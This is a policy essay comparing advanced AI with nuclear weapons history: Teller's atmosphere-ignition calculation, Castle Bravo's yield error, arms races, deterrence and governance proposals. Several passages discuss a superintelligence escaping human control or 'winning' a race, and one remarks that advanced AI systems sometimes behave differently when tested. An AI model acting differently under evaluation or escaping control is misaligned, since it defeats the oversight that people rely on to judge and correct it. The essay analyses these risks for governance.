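AI safety research is harder to separate from capability research than the lock on a bomb is from the bomb. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful commercially and militarily. A test of whether a model can break into power stations may reveal a good deal about how to do so. Governments could start by sharing methods for containing and monitoring AI, which give a rival less military help, and keep the most dangerous test material to themselves.

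The receiver may also suspect a trick. After 2001, American officials considered helping Pakistan with permissive action links but decided against it, and some Pakistanis feared that American devices would contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons. A Chinese laboratory would have similar doubts about American safety software it could not inspect. Publishing the code and the research behind it would let Chinese engineers check the software and build their own version.

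## How far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds

Plans for AI treaties, deterrents and crash programmes all draw on nuclear history, so their value depends partly on how similar AI is to nuclear weapons. According to Rendall and colleagues, the dangers of being overtaken by a rival and triggering a war are familiar from past arms races, but the danger of losing control of the technology itself is new. Nuclear history therefore helps most in judging the race argument and least in judging the control argument.

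### Second place in the nuclear race

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and eight of them got the bomb after the United States did. The Soviet Union was four years behind, and North Korea was 61. None of the eight lost its independence while it was behind. But this count leaves out countries that never finished a bomb, such as Iraq, whose reactor Israel bombed in 1981.

Countries that built nuclear weapons late could still catch up enough to deter an attack, because extra warheads add little once a country can destroy its enemy's cities after a surprise attack. China reached that point with a few hundred warheads. AI has no obvious point at which a country has enough. Better models might keep improving a country's research, manufacturing and hacking, so a country that stayed two years behind might never become safe. We can't tell from nuclear history whether this will happen.

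AI is hard to count, as missiles were at first. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, and this "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 presidential election. Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead. Governments are now arguing about an AI gap they cannot measure, and satellites will not settle the argument because they cannot show how capable a model is.

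### Nuclear power and the shortfall argument

The American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s showed that a military lead can bring little political gain. The closest civilian parallel is nuclear power. In 1954, Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear plants now produce about a tenth of the world's electricity. The physics was sound, but high costs, slow construction and fear of accidents kept many countries from building more plants.

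The limited use of nuclear power is the kind of disappointment predicted for AI in the shortfall argument, and it was not an existential disaster. People burned more coal and gas instead, which harmed their health and the climate, but they can still build reactors if they change their minds.

The columnist Andreas Kluth points out in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that superintelligence could bring much larger benefits than nuclear technology, including cures for diseases. A society that missed these benefits would lose more, but larger benefits would also give companies and governments more reason to keep trying after a bad start.

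### The fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere

The best nuclear parallel to the control argument is a worry that physicists had three years before the first explosion. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller was studying bomb designs with Robert Oppenheimer's group when he realised that an explosion might be hot enough to make nuclei in the air or the sea fuse together. The energy from that fusion could heat the nearby air until it fused too, and the reaction could spread until the whole atmosphere had burned. One test could then have killed everybody without anyone intending it. Arthur Compton considered this possibility worse than Nazi rule.

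German scientists had a similar worry about fission. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes Albert Speer's recollection that Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control. Hitler sometimes joked that the scientists might set the globe on fire.

The Americans checked at once and decided that it could not happen. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the reasoning in a 1946 paper, which Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes. They compared two rates:

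- how fast nitrogen nuclei in very hot air would release energy by fusing;
- how fast the hot air would lose energy as radiation.

A fire can spread through the air only if fusion releases energy faster than radiation carries it away. Hot electrons give off radiation as they pass close to nuclei, and air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes without heating the air around it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger, assuming, for example, that two nuclei would react whenever they touched.

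Even so, at every temperature the air would lose more energy than fusion released. The paper calls the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It fell as the air got hotter, to a low of about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees. At that temperature, the air would lose about 160 units of energy for every 100 that fusion released, so the reaction would die out.

There were two further protections. Only bombs much larger than any then planned could produce such temperatures, according to the part of the paper quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. If someone did build one, the radiation leaving the hot air would collide with electrons and carry off more of their energy, an effect Compton himself had discovered.

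The paper ended less confidently than it began, allowing for a distant possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way and calling further work highly desirable. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, ruled out a self-sustaining explosion in either the air or the sea. The sea would ignite only if it had about twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as it does and a bomb of 20 million megatons set it off.

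Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* cites a 1959 magazine article reporting that Compton would go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. It is unclear how anyone could have calculated that number. A safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of energies, not a probability. If the physics was right, the chance of a fire was zero, so the risk was that the physicists had made a mistake.

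Still, the reported limit shows how small a risk of extinction someone in charge might think acceptable. The median answer from AI researchers in AI Impacts' survey was a 5% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, which is more than 16,000 times that limit. The 5% is an opinion about everything that might go wrong with future AI, while Compton's limit was for one test, but it is hard to imagine him approving a test with a risk anywhere near 5%.

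### Castle Bravo and the chance of a mistake

Ord credits the physicists with taking the danger seriously but criticises how they checked it. Secrecy kept outside scientists from reviewing the work, and the people doing the work wanted the bomb to go ahead. He suggests the project could have asked a second team to study the problem independently, and another to make the strongest case for stopping. He also doubts that a few scientists in one country had the right to decide for everybody. Bethe (1946) answered the public's questions about a burning atmosphere in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, after three atomic bombs had exploded.

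Ord cites the Castle Bravo test to show that such experts could be badly wrong. In this test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

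For decades, people blamed a reaction that the designers had left out. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. Neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Fast neutrons also turn lithium-7 into tritium, but the designers supposedly assumed it would contribute nothing. Ord repeats this explanation, which also appears in well-known histories and in Los Alamos's own documents.

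Lithium-7 probably does not explain why the Bravo test's yield exceeded the forecast. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, agree that scientists knew little about lithium-7 before the test. The scientists' estimate of how readily it produces tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But modern computer codes at Los Alamos show that lithium-7 added little to Bravo's yield, and a colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect faults elsewhere in the forecast, perhaps in how it described materials under extreme conditions, but say the real reason may never be fully understood.

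The correction makes Bravo a more worrying example. Some of the best physicists in the world were wrong by a factor of two, and their successors still do not know why. If the designers had only overlooked one reaction, later scientists could avoid the mistake by checking their lists of reactions more carefully.

An error of that size could have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6, but this does not show that the ignition calculation was unsafe. Bravo's forecast was a best guess, which can easily be too low. The ignition paper calculated an upper limit using far too pessimistic assumptions, and the safety factor fell to 1.6 only at temperatures no planned bomb could reach. Ord is more convincing when he says that the chance of a major error should have been below 1% and that nobody could show it was.

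The designers of Bravo survived their mistake and could improve their next forecast, but nobody could have learned from a mistake about whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. OpenAI could also learn from the Hugging Face attack, by studying what had happened and changing its training. People could not do the same after a superintelligence had permanently escaped their control.

### Why nobody can do this calculation for superintelligence

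Physicists could calculate whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere because they knew which quantities to compare. Air contains only a few kinds of nuclei, the size of a nucleus limits how often it can react, and the laws of radiation are the same whoever builds the bomb. Unlike nitrogen, advanced AI systems sometimes behave differently when they are being tested.

Joe Carlsmith's model of safe development also compares two quantities, but nobody knows how to measure one of them, the highest level of capability that a developer can handle safely. That level may depend on the system's goals, which its builders do not know.

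An intelligence explosion looks more like a physics problem because it resembles a chain reaction. Suppose each round of improvement in AI makes possible another round k times as large. If k is 0.9, all the rounds add up to only ten times the first, and progress dies out. If k is 1.1, the gain 50 rounds later is about 117 times as large as the first. The outcome depends on whether k stays above 1, and nobody has found a limit on k like the one that the size of a nitrogen nucleus puts on the rate of fusion in the atmosphere.

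Pessimistic assumptions do not help much either. Ord describes a 1939 argument between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard over what it meant to be conservative. Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming there would be one and taking precautions. The ignition paper was conservative in Szilard's sense, and this was informative because even an exaggerated danger turned out to be limited. But the worst assumption about a superintelligence is that it can do anything, in which case no precaution is enough, and anyone who assumes less has to justify the limit.

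Without a calculation, AI developers lack the strongest form of reassurance against a takeover, but that isn't evidence that one is likely. In 1942, Oppenheimer's group could calculate within months whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. AI developers have to rely on tests of weaker systems and judge how far the results will carry over to stronger ones.

### Using the same history for opposite policies

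Nuclear comparisons have strong appeal in Washington. Besides the proposal for an AI Manhattan Project, *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. An opinion article on the website Common Dreams argues against such a project on the grounds that the threat of a German bomb had largely faded by the time the American effort was under way, and that the effort left the world on the brink of annihilation.

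In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) accepts that there is a race and wants the kind of doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War. He sees two races, one between about five American companies and one between the United States and China, and thinks neither is properly under control. His model is the 1957 book on nuclear strategy in which Henry Kissinger argued that threats of all-out nuclear war were too dangerous to be believable.

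Ferguson is right that governments need to think about this, but nuclear doctrine and arms control took years to develop during the Cold War. Kissinger's book appeared twelve years after Hiroshima, and the first treaty to limit American and Soviet missiles came in 1972, ten years after the Cuban missile crisis had nearly caused a war. If AI is changing as quickly as Ferguson fears, a doctrine that takes as long to develop will arrive too late.

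The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* (2025) argues that nuclear policy experts are well placed to help with AI safety because they understand arms races and crises in which leaders have little time to decide. Gibbons cites RAND's *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025) as an attempt to apply lessons from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that 1968 treaty, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and in return received access to civilian nuclear technology. This bargain depends on keeping civilian technology separate from weapons, but the same AI model may serve both purposes.

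Gibbons thinks nuclear comparisons are leading AI policy astray, but she finds one of them useful. The head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people, much as an American president can order a nuclear attack alone. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's power, and some members of Congress want to limit it.

The comparison fails after the decision to launch a missile or release a model. A president knows roughly what the missile will do, but a company leaves the model's use to strangers, some of whom may want to attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. AI therefore needs controls on what users can do with a model, as well as rules about who may decide to release it.

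The philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung also object that using the Manhattan Project as a model encourages people to see alignment as a technical problem that a large enough team could solve once and for all. The project had an obvious test of success, because the bomb would either explode or not. An AI system can behave well in some situations and not in others, and people disagree about whose intentions it should follow.

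### When the weapon is a player

Kluth defends nuclear metaphors but also shows where they fail. In 1953, Oppenheimer compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Kluth finds this too optimistic for AI, because scorpions that know the danger can settle into a stable standoff. He prefers the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither would deliberately start a fire, but either could cause one by accident. Kluth adds that with AI, the matches could spark by themselves and build new matches.

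Katja Grace made a related point in "AI is not an arms race", published in *Time* in May 2023. One side can win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but in a race to build superintelligence the AI itself might win, so hurrying could make everybody lose.

The closest nuclear equivalent to losing control of AI is probably the Soviet "dead hand" system, which Rendall and colleagues cite as a precedent for automating launch decisions. It was meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. It could start a catastrophe that nobody still alive had ordered, but it could not benefit from victory, improve itself or persuade anyone to leave it switched on. So although people have lost control of events in nuclear history, no weapon has taken control from them.

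Grace's objection applies only if developers might lose control of the system. If a superintelligence reliably obeyed its owner, the race would be much more like an ordinary one. So people who disagree about the nuclear comparison are often disagreeing about the control argument.

### Eighty years without a nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Rendall and colleagues think this has made governments complacent, so that they behave as if deterrence will work forever, although it is almost certain to fail in the long run. They fear that early success in aligning AI could have the same effect.

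A long peace is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1% every year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be 45%, and the chance of getting through 500 years would be below 1%. People who had lived through the first 80 years could easily conclude that the danger was over.

Eventual failure is nearly certain only if the yearly risk stays above some minimum. If the risk started at 1% and halved every ten years, the chance of never having a nuclear war would be about 82%. So governments have to keep reducing the risk, which they are unlikely to do if they think the problem is solved.

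The lesson also applies to AI, but nuclear deterrence has involved much the same weapons for decades, while each new AI model is a different system. Ten years of well-behaved models would therefore be even weaker evidence about the eleventh year than ten years of nuclear peace, particularly if the newest model was the first that could have escaped control.

### The main differences

One difference is the speed of change. Nuclear weapons also improved very quickly at first, growing about a thousandfold in power between Hiroshima and the Bravo test. But Bravo is still the largest American test, because armed forces had little use for bigger explosions. The means of making bombs kept improving, however. Ord notes that after the war, small teams developed centrifuges about 50 times as efficient at enriching uranium as the Manhattan Project's methods. Cheaper AI training is more like better centrifuges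 than bigger bombs, because it puts the technology within reach of more people.

Advanced AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns it. Governments built the first atomic bombs and have controlled nuclear weapons ever since. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 research projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to compete at the frontier today, but a treaty between two governments would still have to bind companies that neither government owns.

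| Question | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can the weapon itself win? | No, because it has no goals | Possibly, if a superintelligence escapes control |
| Can outsiders count it? | Missiles and bombers, mostly; stored warheads are harder | Large data centres, partly; the abilities of models, poorly |
| Who owns it? | Nine governments | Mostly private companies, and anyone who downloads a published model |
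| Does it have civilian uses? | Reactors do, but bombs have almost none | Many, often with the same model that has military uses |
| How fast does it change? | Very fast until the mid-1950s, then more slowly | Noticeably within months |
| Does second place survive? | So far, yes | Unknown; more likely if leads are short or nuclear deterrents still work |
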